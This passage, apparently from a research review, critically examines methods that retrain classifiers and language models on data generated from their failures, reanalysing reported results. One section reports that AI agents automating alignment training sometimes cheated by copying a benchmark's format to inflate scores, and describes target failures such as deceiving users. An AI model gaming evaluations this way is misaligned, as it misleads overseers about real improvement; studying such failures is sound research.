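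Random errors also helped little. Without weighting, they lowered the number of confident errors by 0.5 per cent on IMDB and 4 per cent on MRPC, compared with the 14 and 6 per cent that Lippmann and colleagues reported for BERT under the same attack. The two studies' counts are not comparable, because Chen made two passes through the training data instead of ten, used a smaller version of BERT for MRPC and spam, and had twice as many IMDB test reviews. Before any repair, Chen counted six times as many confident errors on IMDB as Lippmann and colleagues, but fewer than half as many on MRPC. Still, if different training settings can shrink the reduction on IMDB from 14 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the method may be less dependable than the main study suggests.

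The best result on IMDB, 9,851, is only 1.7 per cent below the original count. In that condition, accuracy under attack fell from 24.1 to 21.5 per cent, so the attack flipped more predictions. Weighting is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the data values in this condition were all between about 0.50 and 0.55. Multiplying every loss by nearly the same number has little effect, at least with the usual optimisers for BERT. Chen ran each condition once, so the difference could easily be chance.

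### When the classifier has fewer right answers to lose

Chen's largest reductions come from classifiers that became worse at their task. On MRPC, high-value errors with weighting cut the count by 19 per cent, from 387 to 313, but accuracy fell from 81.0 to 67.4 per cent. About two thirds of the MRPC test pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "same meaning" would score almost as well.

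The count fell because the retrained classifier got about 235 fewer pairs right before the attack, leaving fewer correct predictions to flip. The accuracies imply that the attack flipped 1,123 of the original classifier's predictions and about 895 after retraining. The share of these flips that were confident was 34 per cent before retraining and 35 per cent after. Chen notices the loss of accuracy but attributes the lower count to lower confidence overall.

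Spam has the same problem, and it produced the thesis's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 32.7%". The figure counts errors above a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.65, which fell from 1,194 to 804 with high-value errors and weighting. Accuracy fell from 37.1 to 32.2 per cent, although the abstract says it stayed at the same level. Both accuracies are poor for a task with two labels, where guessing at random would score about 50 per cent and always choosing the class that makes up most of the text messages would score 86 per cent.

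The fall in accuracy amounts to about 273 more errors on the 5,574 unaltered messages. At the usual threshold of 0.65, confident errors under attack fell by 238, but that count covers only predictions that the attack flipped, so it omits these new errors. Most of them were probably confident too, because the classifier's average confidence was about 96 per cent. The retrained classifier may therefore have made more confident errors in total than the original.

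The thesis also compares the 32.7 per cent reduction with a 21.1 per cent reduction for random errors on spam, but Chen did not run that condition. The 21.1 per cent matches the result of weighting alone, which lowered the count from 1,194 to 942. With random errors on MRPC, weighting raised the number of confident errors from 371 to 387, which contradicts Chen's claim that weighting is always worth using because it reduced them in every setting.

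For spam, Chen had 317 labelled text messages for estimating the data values. A more obvious repair would have been to add them directly to the training data, which would have given a classifier trained only on long emails its first examples of short messages.

All the new texts in the thesis came from hypotheses, so its experiments can't show whether the hypotheses helped. They do suggest that a fall in confident errors means little unless accuracy on unaltered texts holds up, and that the count of confident errors should include those the classifier makes without any attack.

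### Repeating the procedure over several rounds

Retraining can remove some blind spots and create others, which is a reason to collect new errors and repeat the process. In *Let's Synthesize Step by Step*, Wang, Zhou and Sachan (2023) had already used several rounds for a related purpose, training a small model with very little labelled data. They had a large language model write most of the training set.

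The large model first writes a starting set of examples using rationales, which are short explanations. The small model trains on this set, and the researchers collect its errors. The large model then writes more examples like the ones the small model got wrong. The small model trains again, and the process repeats.

The rationales are written before the small model has made any errors, so they cannot be diagnoses of those errors. In the later rounds, the large model works from the misclassified examples, with no separate step for stating a cause. The procedure is therefore a natural control for Lippmann's method. One could run it twice from the same errors and ask for a hypothesis before each new text in only one of the runs. Wang and colleagues were instead studying how to make a generated dataset more like real data.

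Generating examples over several rounds also makes evaluation harder. If researchers collect errors from the same validation set each time, the training data gradually adapts to that set, and improvement on it becomes a less reliable sign of improvement on new data. They need a separate test set that they don't use to generate examples or decide when to stop.

Later methods kept the basic loop. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes LLM2LLM, in which a teacher model writes new examples from the errors of a fine-tuned student model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares its method with a baseline by Zhao and colleagues, which profiles a model's weaknesses and uses the profile to guide data generation. Such a profile comes closer than a list of errors to explaining why the model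 fails. But the comparison does not isolate the profile's effect, because the methods also differ in how they filter the new data.

### Testing the examples before training on them

AdaTest, introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), adds the step that Lippmann and colleagues left out. A language model (GPT-3 in Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments) proposes inputs that the classifier might get wrong, the classifier labels them, and a person decides which labels are real errors.

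A test in AdaTest is a text with an expected result. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user groups tests into topics, such as immigration, and the search runs as follows:

1. AdaTest gives GPT-3 about seven existing tests from a topic, usually placing those the classifier fails most badly towards the end, where they have more influence.
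2. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests.
3. The classifier labels them all, and AdaTest sorts them by how badly the classifier failed.
4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and may sort them into narrower topics.
5. The tests that the user keeps go into the next prompt.

The user is needed because some apparent failures are mistakes by GPT-3. In one round, GPT-3 proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user rejected the proposal.

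Repeating the search can turn a slight weakness into a confident error. One user started with "This is not good", and a commercial sentiment classifier gave it a probability of 0 of being positive. The probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, two rounds of suggestions later, to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The user can also get a good idea of what is wrong from the sequence, because the later sentences all put the negation in "I didn't think" instead of next to "good".

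Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with experience in machine learning to search for failures in eight-minute sessions. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing tests. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content filter flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. These participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference.

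To repair the classifier, the user fine-tunes it on the failed tests and then searches again. The second search can find errors that the fine-tuning caused but that overall accuracy would not reveal. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier on neutral statements about immigration, it often labelled strongly negative ones as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The user could then add these errors to the training data and retrain. In Lippmann's procedure, a similar overcorrection might affect too few of the test texts to be noticed.

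Ribeiro and Lundberg report that this loop fixed errors reliably without adding new ones, whereas training on examples from templates or ordinary GPT-3 prompts did not. In one case study, a classifier trained on the loop's data scored 11.1 points higher on F1 than one trained on data an expert had generated with GPT-3. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its findings are right. Because both methods used GPT-3, the gap is more likely to come from AdaTest running the examples on the classifier and a person checking them than from the larger model's knowledge alone.

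AdaTest does not require anyone to state the cause of an error, though its topic names serve partly as hypotheses. A name such as "Immigration" describes where the classifier fails, and GPT-3 can use it to write tests for a topic that is still empty. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a version for image classifiers that gives descriptions a larger role. A user describes a group of images, and AdaVision retrieves matching ones from a large public collection, so the user can check whether the classifier fails on that group before trying to fix it.

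### Guiding image generation by the classifier's uncertainty

A method can also generate difficult examples without describing them. Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, do this for image classifiers with a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, their method estimates what the finished image will look like, runs the classifier on the estimate and measures the classifier's uncertainty. It then adjusts the step to raise that uncertainty.

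Each image is labeled with the class named in its prompt, so the label will be wrong if the adjustment moves the image too far from that class. Hayden and colleagues set the size of the adjustment so that the classifier's probability for the intended class is lower than for ordinary generated images but still well above zero. The resulting images often show the object partly hidden, cut off or from an unusual angle.

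Their main measure of uncertainty uses several copies of the classifier's last layers. They train the copies to differ from each other, then calculate

uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Entropy is 0 bits for a fully certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. Suppose one copy gives a label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each copy's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both copies give 0.5, the uncertainty is 0. The image is ambiguous to both copies, and training on it would probably teach the classifier little.

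This measure might detect some confident errors, because in the first case each copy is confident but the copies contradict each other. However, images on which all the copies are confidently wrong would score close to zero, and those are the clearest cases of a blind spot. Hayden and colleagues report accuracy but not the number of confident errors, so it is unclear whether the method reduces them.

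Averaged over four small image datasets, accuracy was 32 per cent with the original data alone, 60 per cent after adding images from hand-written prompts, and 82 per cent after adding the same number of guided images. Guiding with simple entropy, which is high whenever the classifier is unsure, worked almost as well as guiding with disagreement between copies of the classifier.

Hayden and colleagues also tested whether text prompts could replace the guidance. On a flower dataset, one model captioned the guided images, and a program picked out words unlike any in the captions of real images. A language model summarised these captions and words in new prompts. The diffusion model then generated images from the prompts without access to the classifier.

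| Images added to the flower dataset | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 74.1 |
| from hand-written prompts | 78.8 |
| from prompts based on descriptions of guided images | 84.3 |
| guided images themselves | 90.9 |

Prompts made from the descriptions beat 40 hand-written prompts for each kind of flower, so the descriptions evidently kept some useful information, though not all of it, because the guided images did better still. If descriptions of unusual views help this much, a good hypothesis about a text classifier might help in the same way.

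But the comparison has a similar gap to the one in Lippmann's study. The hand-written prompts differ from the others in who wrote them, how varied they are and how they relate to the classifier. A fairer control would put ordinary generated images through the same captioning and summarising steps. If the resulting prompts also reached 84 per cent, the gain would come from unusual words rather than the classifier's uncertainty. The descriptions also concern what the images show, and nobody asked why the classifier found those images hard.

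### A comparison with untargeted examples

*Towards Continual Expansion of Data Coverage* (Go, 2025) includes the control that Lippmann and colleagues lacked, though for a different task. The model detects cars, buses, trucks, bikes and pedestrians in pictures from wide-angle traffic cameras. Go deliberately unbalanced the training data by including only afternoon scenes.

A language model rewrites the caption of a real picture in five ways, and an image generator draws a picture for each version. A larger detector then labels the five pictures, and Go measures how much the small detector's output differs from those labels. The captions with the largest and smallest differences form a pair, and the language model trains on many such pairs until it is more likely to write captions that lead to difficult pictures.

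Choosing pictures on which the small and larger detectors differ greatly finds difficult pictures without a hypothesis, but it relies on the larger detector being right. A large difference may mean that the larger detector made the mistake, and it had trained on the same afternoon scenes. The captions also give little insight into the small detector's weaknesses. In all 20 captions that Go examined, the language model had added mood words such as "serene" or "bustling".

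Go compared the method with two alternatives that used the same image generator. One reused the original captions without targeting errors. The other used prompts that researchers had written after analyzing the detector's failures in detail, so they are close to human-written hypotheses. Each batch contained 15,935 pictures, five times as many as the original training set. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

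| Pictures added | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.335 |
| one batch from original captions | 0.376 |
| two batches from original captions | 0.378 |
| one from original captions, one from error analysis | 0.374 |
| one from original captions, one from the trained language model | 0.381 |

Most of the improvement came from the first untargeted batch. The trained language model then added 0.003 more than a second untargeted batch did, about the same as the variation between runs. With two larger detectors, its advantage was 0.001 or less. The difference was similarly small on a separate score for objects that the detector still missed after the first batch (0.363 against 0.361).

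The prompts based on error analysis did slightly worse than the untargeted captions, even though their authors had studied the failures closely. One detection dataset is not enough to conclude that explanations are useless, especially as the detector had already received a large untargeted batch. But the result shows how much of an apparent benefit from targeting can come from generated data alone.

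The scores for individual kinds of object suggest that the error analysis had some effect where it was intended to. Compared with a second untargeted batch, the prompts based on this analysis raised the score for pedestrians from 0.189 to 0.218. They also lowered the score for trucks from 0.368 to 0.332, even though they nearly doubled the number of trucks in the training data.

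## Evidence from larger models trained on data written from their failures

Researchers have adapted the repair procedure to models that write free-form answers. They collect a model's failures, have a language model write new questions and answers based on them, and train the original model on these examples. Two of the studies below compare this with training on an equal amount of synthetic data that does not target the model's failures, a control that Lippmann and colleagues lacked. Targeted data did better in most of these comparisons, but untargeted data usually produced at least half as much improvement.

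### What counts as a failure

A model that writes free text has no single probability that could serve as its confidence. Asked which colours a sweater has, it could write "pink, green and white", "green, white and pink" or "mostly pink, with a green and white pattern". The model splits its probability among these wordings, so each can be improbable even when nearly all the probability goes to answers that name the same colours.

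Researchers therefore usually judge the answer itself. If the question has a short known answer, they check whether the model's answer matches it. For open questions, they have another model grade the answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. They can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Judging answers finds errors but doesn't show which ones the model was confident about.

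New examples are also harder to write. A film review needs only the label "negative", but a maths problem needs a full solution, and in supervised training the model learns to reproduce every word of it. If the solution consists of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | question, earlier words),

so a wrong step gets as much weight as a right one. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, give an example with a room whose length is 7 metres less than twice its breadth and whose perimeter is 40 metres. The correct length is 11 metres. Llama 3 8B, the model they wanted to repair, counted the breadth twice but the length only once, and answered 17. If the teacher model made the same mistake, training would reinforce it.

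In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so the teacher model has to provide a way of marking answers instead of a perfect solution. In GRPO, a common version, the adjustment for answer *i* depends on

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores,

where *r*ᵢ is the score of that answer. If eight answers all score zero, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. This changes which failures are worth training on. In supervised training, an example that the model gets badly wrong causes a large adjustment, but in GRPO the model has to succeed at least some of the time.

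### Four ways to turn failures into training data

Stan and colleagues used the method most similar to Lippmann's. They repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with GPT-4o as the teacher model. From the training sets of four public benchmarks, they selected questions that LLaVA got completely wrong and GPT-4o got right. They then gave GPT-4o the image, the question, the correct answer and LLaVA's answer, which is more information than Lippmann's teacher model had. GPT-4o described the likely causes of the error and wrote new questions with answers.

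When LLaVA described a pink, green and white sweater as "pink", for example, GPT-4o suggested that LLaVA had focused on the dominant colour, missed the pattern on the upper part, or overlooked the plural in "colors". GPT-4o then wrote new questions, including one about patterns on clothes at a fashion show and another about the colours in a painting. Some new questions used existing images. For others, GPT-4o wrote descriptions, and an image generator made new images from them. GPT-4o then rated each example from 1 to 3, and Stan and colleagues kept only those rated 3. This removed 5 per cent of the examples about infographics, but 81 per cent of those with generated images for VizWiz, a benchmark of photographs taken by visually impaired people. In total, 553,992 examples remained.

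GPT-4o listed several causes at once, so this method has no separate exploration hypothesis. One version of the prompt included an instruction to write examples from entirely different domains, but these examples apply an already named cause to new settings.

Li and colleagues do not put the cause into words at all. Their method, ReverseGen, trains a second model, the proposer, to write questions that the target model fails:

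1. Fine-tune the proposer on existing questions for the task.
2. Have it write new questions, and remove near-duplicates and invalid ones.
3. Have the target model answer them, and separate the questions it fails from those it passes.
4. Train the proposer to prefer the kind of question that the target model fails.
5. Have the proposer write a fresh set of questions, and train the target model on them with reference answers.

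For maths and general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini checks the questions and supplies the answers. Step 4 uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a failed question *x*⁺ and a passed question *x*⁻, the loss is

*L* = −ln σ(β [ln(π(*x*⁺)/π₀(*x*⁺)) − ln(π(*x*⁻)/π₀(*x*⁻))]),

where π is the proposer's current probability of writing the question, π₀ is its probability before this step, σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the proposer becomes four times as likely to write the failed question and half as likely to write the other, the loss drops to 0.59. The proposer may pick up what the failures have in common, but it stores this in its parameters, where nobody can read it or check it.

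Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs*, look for gaps in medical knowledge. Their method, SENATOR, starts from a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts such as "liothyronine treats thyroid gland carcinoma". The model has to complete each fact, and its uncertainty about the fact is

*I* = −log₂ *P*(correct completion).

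The measure is 1 bit if the model gives the correct completion a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits if it gives 1/64. Since the graph provides the correct completion, the measure is high both when the model is unsure and when it is confidently wrong, so it can detect unknown unknowns. But it is also high when a fact has many correct completions. If ten drugs treat a disease and the model gives each a probability of 1/10, each fact scores 3.3 bits, even though the model has learned all ten.

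SENATOR then searches the graph for chains of facts with high structural entropy,

*H* = −Σ (*d*ᵤ/*D*) log₂(*d*ᵤ/*D*),

where *d*ᵤ is the total number of bits for the facts about item *u*, and *D* is the sum of *d*ᵤ over all items in the part of the graph being searched. Wei and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the model knows the area poorly. However, doubling the uncertainty of every fact leaves *H* unchanged, because the formula uses only shares of the total. It can identify the least certain places within an area, but it cannot distinguish an area the model knows well from one it knows poorly. It also favours well-connected items. A common disease with 40 facts at 0.5 bits each has a larger *d*ᵤ than a rare disease with 4 facts at 4 bits each.

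The model being repaired writes a question and answer from each chain. Nobody states why the model failed or looks for a second cause. This may matter less for missing facts, since not knowing a fact is enough to explain getting it wrong.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of each question before training. In its computer science experiment, one model writes a question about a research paper. Qwen3.5-4B, the model being improved, and a model about a hundred times larger then try to answer it. The question passes if the larger model averages at least 0.65 out of 1, the smaller one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise the first model gets written feedback and tries again from a different angle, on average 6.6 times for each accepted question.

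In their legal experiment, the feedback also describes how the smaller model failed. One example is that its answers all recite the same boilerplate, so the next question should require it to apply the court's ruling step by step. This description is close to a generative hypothesis, and the new angle resembles an exploration hypothesis. But the feedback is meant to produce a useful question, and nobody checks whether the description is correct. In earlier work that Kulikov and colleagues cite, Khan and colleagues (2025) also had an agent write training data in response to a model's errors and successes.

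| Study | New examples used | Cause put into words | Second cause explored | Untargeted synthetic data of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and colleagues | up to 124,922 per training run | yes | several causes listed at once | no, but four other synthetic datasets |
| Li and colleagues | 7,903 (maths); 2,448 or 10,000 (honesty) | no | no | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | 26,000 or 128,000 | no | no | no |
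| Kulikov and colleagues | 1,300 to 9,000 | partly, as feedback | new angles after each rejection | yes |

### Whether the stated causes are right

Stan and colleagues asked five people to rate 209 of GPT-4o's explanations from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.81, so they concluded that the explanations usually identified the true cause. But the raters could only judge whether an explanation fitted the image and the wrong answer. Johnson and colleagues found that hypotheses that fitted their photographs well were no more likely than others to hold for new photographs.

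Many explanations are also too vague to test. When Stan and colleagues grouped them by similarity, the two largest groups were "incomplete context understanding" (24 per cent) and "weakness in visual analysis" (19 per cent), which would fit almost any error about an image. "Blurriness" (12 per cent) is more useful, because one could test it by sharpening the photograph and asking LLaVA again.

In one experiment on a single type of cause, LLaVA was trained with 10,579 extra examples written for failures of object recognition, then tested on six image classification datasets. Accuracy rose from 21 to 52 per cent on iNaturalist, from 75 to 81 on MNIST and from 40 to 96 on a two-way version of Oxford Pets, and changed by less than one point on the other three. The original 40 per cent on Oxford Pets is worse than guessing, so LLaVA may have struggled more with the format of the question than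 with recognising the animals, and the new examples could have taught it the format. Training on the same number of examples from another group of causes would help test this explanation.

A stronger teacher model didn't consistently produce better training data. When Stan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, the gain on infographics rose from 2.7 to 7.0 per cent, while the gain on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, fell from 10 to 3.5 per cent. If accurate diagnosis were the main reason for the improvement, GPT-4o should have produced the larger gain on both.

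### Synthetic examples against real ones

Stan and colleagues also compared their synthetic examples with equal numbers of real ones from the same benchmarks. They trained every version of LLaVA on the same 624,610 original examples and added extra data for some versions.

| Benchmark | Extra examples | No extra data | Real | Synthetic | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 10,074 | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 (86,000 examples) |
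| ScienceQA | 5,585 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 (21,984) |
| OK-VQA | 9,009 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 (124,922) |

Extra real data helped more than synthetic data on InfoVQA, but it made LLaVA slightly worse on the other two benchmarks, so it was easy to beat there. For OK-VQA, the likely reason is that the extra real examples were repeats, since LLaVA's standard training mixture already includes about 9,000 OK-VQA questions. The 13 per cent improvement that Stan and colleagues report for OK-VQA is relative to LLaVA trained with the extra real data. Relative to LLaVA without extra data, the improvement is 7.5 per cent, or 4.3 points.

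The synthetic data is still useful where real examples are scarce. GPT-4o wrote the 9,009 examples for OK-VQA from just 607 failures. But in one case, nearly fourteen times as many examples added only 0.2 points.

### Targeted against untargeted synthetic examples

Li and colleagues tested whether targeting the failures helped by skipping step 4, so that the proposer wrote questions without information about which ones the target model fails. A comparison with real data cannot show this, because GPT-4o might have written equally good examples from questions that LLaVA answered correctly. For maths, every method supplied 7,903 training examples. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GSM-Plus, which alters those problems to make them harder.

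| Training data for Llama 3 8B | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.89 | 58.78 |
| WizardMath, questions of varied difficulty | 80.05 | 58.75 |
| LLM2LLM, questions similar to known failures | 80.14 | 57.67 |
| proposer without step 4 | 81.44 | 59.00 |
| proposer with step 4 | 80.93 | 59.31 |

Training the proposer on failures made no clear difference. The score was half a point lower than the control's on GSM8K, or about seven of the 1,319 problems, and 0.3 points higher on GSM-Plus. The control was also partly targeted, because the proposer had started from 10,000 questions that Llama had failed, so the comparison tests only the additional benefit of step 4.

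In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a strong maths model to write the questions, without training it on failures. They gave it three example questions at a time, either a random mixture or all difficult for Llama. Llama scored about one point higher on both tests when the examples were difficult, but training on either set of questions left it worse than before.

Their honesty experiment is closer to the problem of unknown unknowns. They wanted another model, Vicuna 7B, to be more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. They measured Vicuna's uncertainty by having it answer each multiple-choice question ten times, and trained it to add "I am unsure" when its answers varied a lot.

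The measure, average precision, ranks the answers from most to least confident. At each correct answer, it takes the share of answers so far that are correct, and then averages these shares. If only the third of four answers is wrong, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. If only the last is wrong, the score is 1. Halving the confidence of every answer would not change the ranking or the score, so this measure avoids the main weakness of counting confident errors.

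| Training data for Vicuna | Examples | Average precision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-written questions | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.2 |
| proposer without step 4 | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.5 |
| proposer with step 4 | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.9 |
| proposer without step 4 | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.8 |
| proposer with step 4 | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.0 |

Here targeting helped at both sizes, by 0.018 and 0.034, but quadrupling the untargeted data helped more, by 0.044. Li and colleagues report an 8.84 per cent improvement over human data, but they compared 10,000 synthetic examples with 2,448 human ones. With equal numbers of examples, average precision was almost the same, and accuracy was more than three points higher with the human data.

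The targeting was also imprecise. Step 4 raised the share of questions that Vicuna was uncertain about from 14 to 24 per cent, but some of those questions were bad. One asks for *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *f* and *g* are both cubic polynomials. The correct result has degree nine, but all four formulas offered are cubic, so the only right choice is "None", which Li and colleagues had added for invalid questions. Vicuna's scattered answers may be due to the question as much as to a gap in its knowledge.

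They also trained Vicuna to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over three test sets, unsafe answers fell from 11 per cent to about 2 per cent after training on untargeted requests, and to below 1 per cent after training on targeted ones. The trained proposer probably also produced many more usable examples, so part of its advantage may come from a larger training set.

Kulikov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for targeting. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on questions from their feedback loop, and separately on an equal number that the same model wrote from an ordinary prompt. The first three rows of the table give average rubric scores out of 100, and the last gives accuracy.

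| Test | Training examples | Before training | Ordinary prompt | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer science, ordinary questions | 1,300 | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| computer science, questions from the loop | 1,300 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| legal benchmark | 2,800 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| science benchmark | 9,000 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

The loop did best in every row. The legal result is the most convincing because the test was independent of both training sets, and two models marked the answers and produced the same ranking. In computer science, a single model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, scored the answers during training and marked the final test. Ordinary questions still accounted for 60 per cent of the total gain on the legal benchmark and about two thirds on the science benchmark.

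The loop's advantage may come more from adjusting difficulty than from targeting blind spots. In law, ordinary questions were too hard for the small model, which often scored zero on all its attempts. The loop made them easier, which raised the model's average score from 16 to 28 out of 100 and gave GRPO more variation to learn from. In computer science, the questions were too easy, and the loop made them harder.

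It is also unclear how much the written feedback contributed. The loop makes several attempts and keeps a question that passes the test, which would improve the data even if the feedback were useless. A fair control would allow the same number of attempts without feedback and apply the same test.

The other two studies lack a comparable control. Stan and colleagues' data outperformed four other synthetic datasets of equal size. With 125,000 examples, for instance, a model trained on their data scored 33.2 on InfoVQA, against 29.6 for CoSyn and 28.8 for ALLaVA. But GPT-4o wrote their examples from InfoVQA's own training questions and images, which would be an advantage even without any diagnosis.

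Wei and colleagues' only baseline was training on 514,000 existing medical examples. Adding SENATOR's questions raised the average over five medical tests from 42.4 to 47.4 for Llama 3 8B and from 47.7 to 52.7 for Qwen2 7B. They attribute the gains to finding the models' deficiencies, but questions from randomly chosen chains of facts might have helped just as much. For Qwen2, more than two thirds of the gain in the average comes from a genetics test on which accuracy rose from 22.5 to 40 per cent. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it has 40 questions and that the model got seven more of them right.

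The quality of SENATOR's questions is another concern. Wei and colleagues checked 501 by hand and found 62 per cent valid. They added a filter as a result, but do not report the share of valid questions after filtering. One question they marked correct was which food contains the compound that people with hyperphosphatemia should avoid, with the answer "hickory nut". The compound is retinol, a form of vitamin A found in many foods. The answer follows from the chain of facts, but many other foods would also fit, so a model that learns it is learning an arbitrary choice.

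### Training on another model's failures

If the benefit came from correcting a model's own weaknesses, data written from another model's failures should help less. Wei and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 on the questions written for Qwen2, and Qwen2 on those written for Llama 3. Both models still improved. The researchers think the models have similar gaps because they learned from similar text.

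Stan and colleagues got similar results when they trained other models on data written from LLaVA's failures. With about 125,000 examples, a version based on Gemma 2B gained more than LLaVA itself on InfoVQA (8.0 points against 6.5) and ScienceQA (2.9 against 2.3), but less on OK-VQA (3.1 against 4.1). A version based on Qwen2 7B gained less than LLaVA on InfoVQA and OK-VQA, but slightly more on ScienceQA.

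Shared weaknesses could explain these results, but so could data that is useful to any model. The same is true of Lippmann's human-written texts, which helped Llama 2 as well as BERT. One set of examples may therefore be enough to repair several models, but the results are weaker support for the idea that each model needs its own diagnosis.

### An early version of a production model

The models above are small research models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic. (This Chen is not the author of the master's thesis.) The early version was closer to a deployed system than the small models are, but it had not yet received most of its safety training and nobody was using it in practice.

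Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to reduce ten known types of failure, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs, by changing only the training data. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, scoring each with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The 65 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 also used the audit to choose among its solutions.

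Sonnet 5 was told which behaviours to reduce but did not have to explain why the model showed them. It could try a training set, measure the result and try another. The experiment had no control with untargeted data, but it suggests that trial and error can correct much of a failure without an explanation of its causes, when the failure can be measured reliably.

Chen and colleagues did not allow training data from a stronger model in their main experiments, which used smaller models. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs instead. Larger training sets did not lead to better scores, and in one set of tests the training objective mattered more than the data. In 10 of 1,601 attempts, the agents cheated by writing training data that copied a benchmark's format, which could raise the score on that benchmark without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

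This kind of search needs a failure that somebody has already found and can measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem they have not solved, and suggest training a model to predict which failures are likely to appear next. The exploration hypothesis is aimed at the same problem, but none of these studies tests whether a second stated cause leads to previously unknown failures.

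## Transfer to ordinary data and harm elsewhere

The main experiment by Lippmann and colleagues leaves open whether the retrained classifier makes fewer confident errors on ordinary texts and whether it makes new errors on texts it used to label correctly.

### How a repair can go too far

When "thoughtless" replaced "haphazard" in a negative review, the teacher model wrote another negative review containing "thoughtless". A classifier trained on the new review could learn that thoughtless film-making is a fault, but it could also learn that any review containing the word is negative.

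A simple classifier shows what happens in the second case. It adds up the words' weights and converts the total *s* to a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that in the favourable review "a moving portrait of a thoughtless father", "moving" has a weight of 1.5 and every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier correctly labels the review positive, with a probability of 0.82. If retraining gives "thoughtless" a weight of −2.5, the total becomes −1 and the probability drops to 0.27. The classifier now labels the review negative with confidence 0.73, which is a new unknown unknown. BERT uses context and might avoid this mistake, but only if its training data shows that the context of "thoughtless" matters.

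Neither main measure in Lippmann's study would reveal such damage. If 30 favourable reviews among the 12,500 in the IMDB test set contained "thoughtless" and the classifier now got them all wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.24 points, well within the one-point change that Lippmann and colleagues regard as stable. The attack tools flip only correct predictions, so these 30 reviews would also be missing from the count of confident errors.

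One remedy is to add examples that show where the correction should stop. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, do this for language models that answer questions and carry out tasks. In one of their cases, a system answered "Michael J. Fox" where the benchmark required "Michael Andrew Fox". A language model then wrote four kinds of example:

- A positive example asks for another actor's full name.
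- A negative example asks for an actress's professional name, so her full name would be wrong.
- A boundary example keeps the clues about Fox but asks for his professional name.
- A stress example asks for a musician's full name and adds articles about other people with a similar name.

For "thoughtless", a negative example could be a favourable review of a film about a thoughtless father. A boundary example could change one phrase in that review so that the word describes the script instead of the father. Yuan and Qian report that their new examples raised scores by 4 to 8 points in three reinforcement learning experiments. These gains come from all four kinds of example together, so they do not show how much the negative and boundary examples contributed.

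*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a trade-off. In its simplified model of a two-label classifier, training on hard examples raises accuracy on hard examples and lowers it on normal ones. If a share *h* of all texts is hard, accuracy on them rises by *g*, and accuracy on the rest falls by *l*, the overall change is

*hg* − (1 − *h*)*l*.

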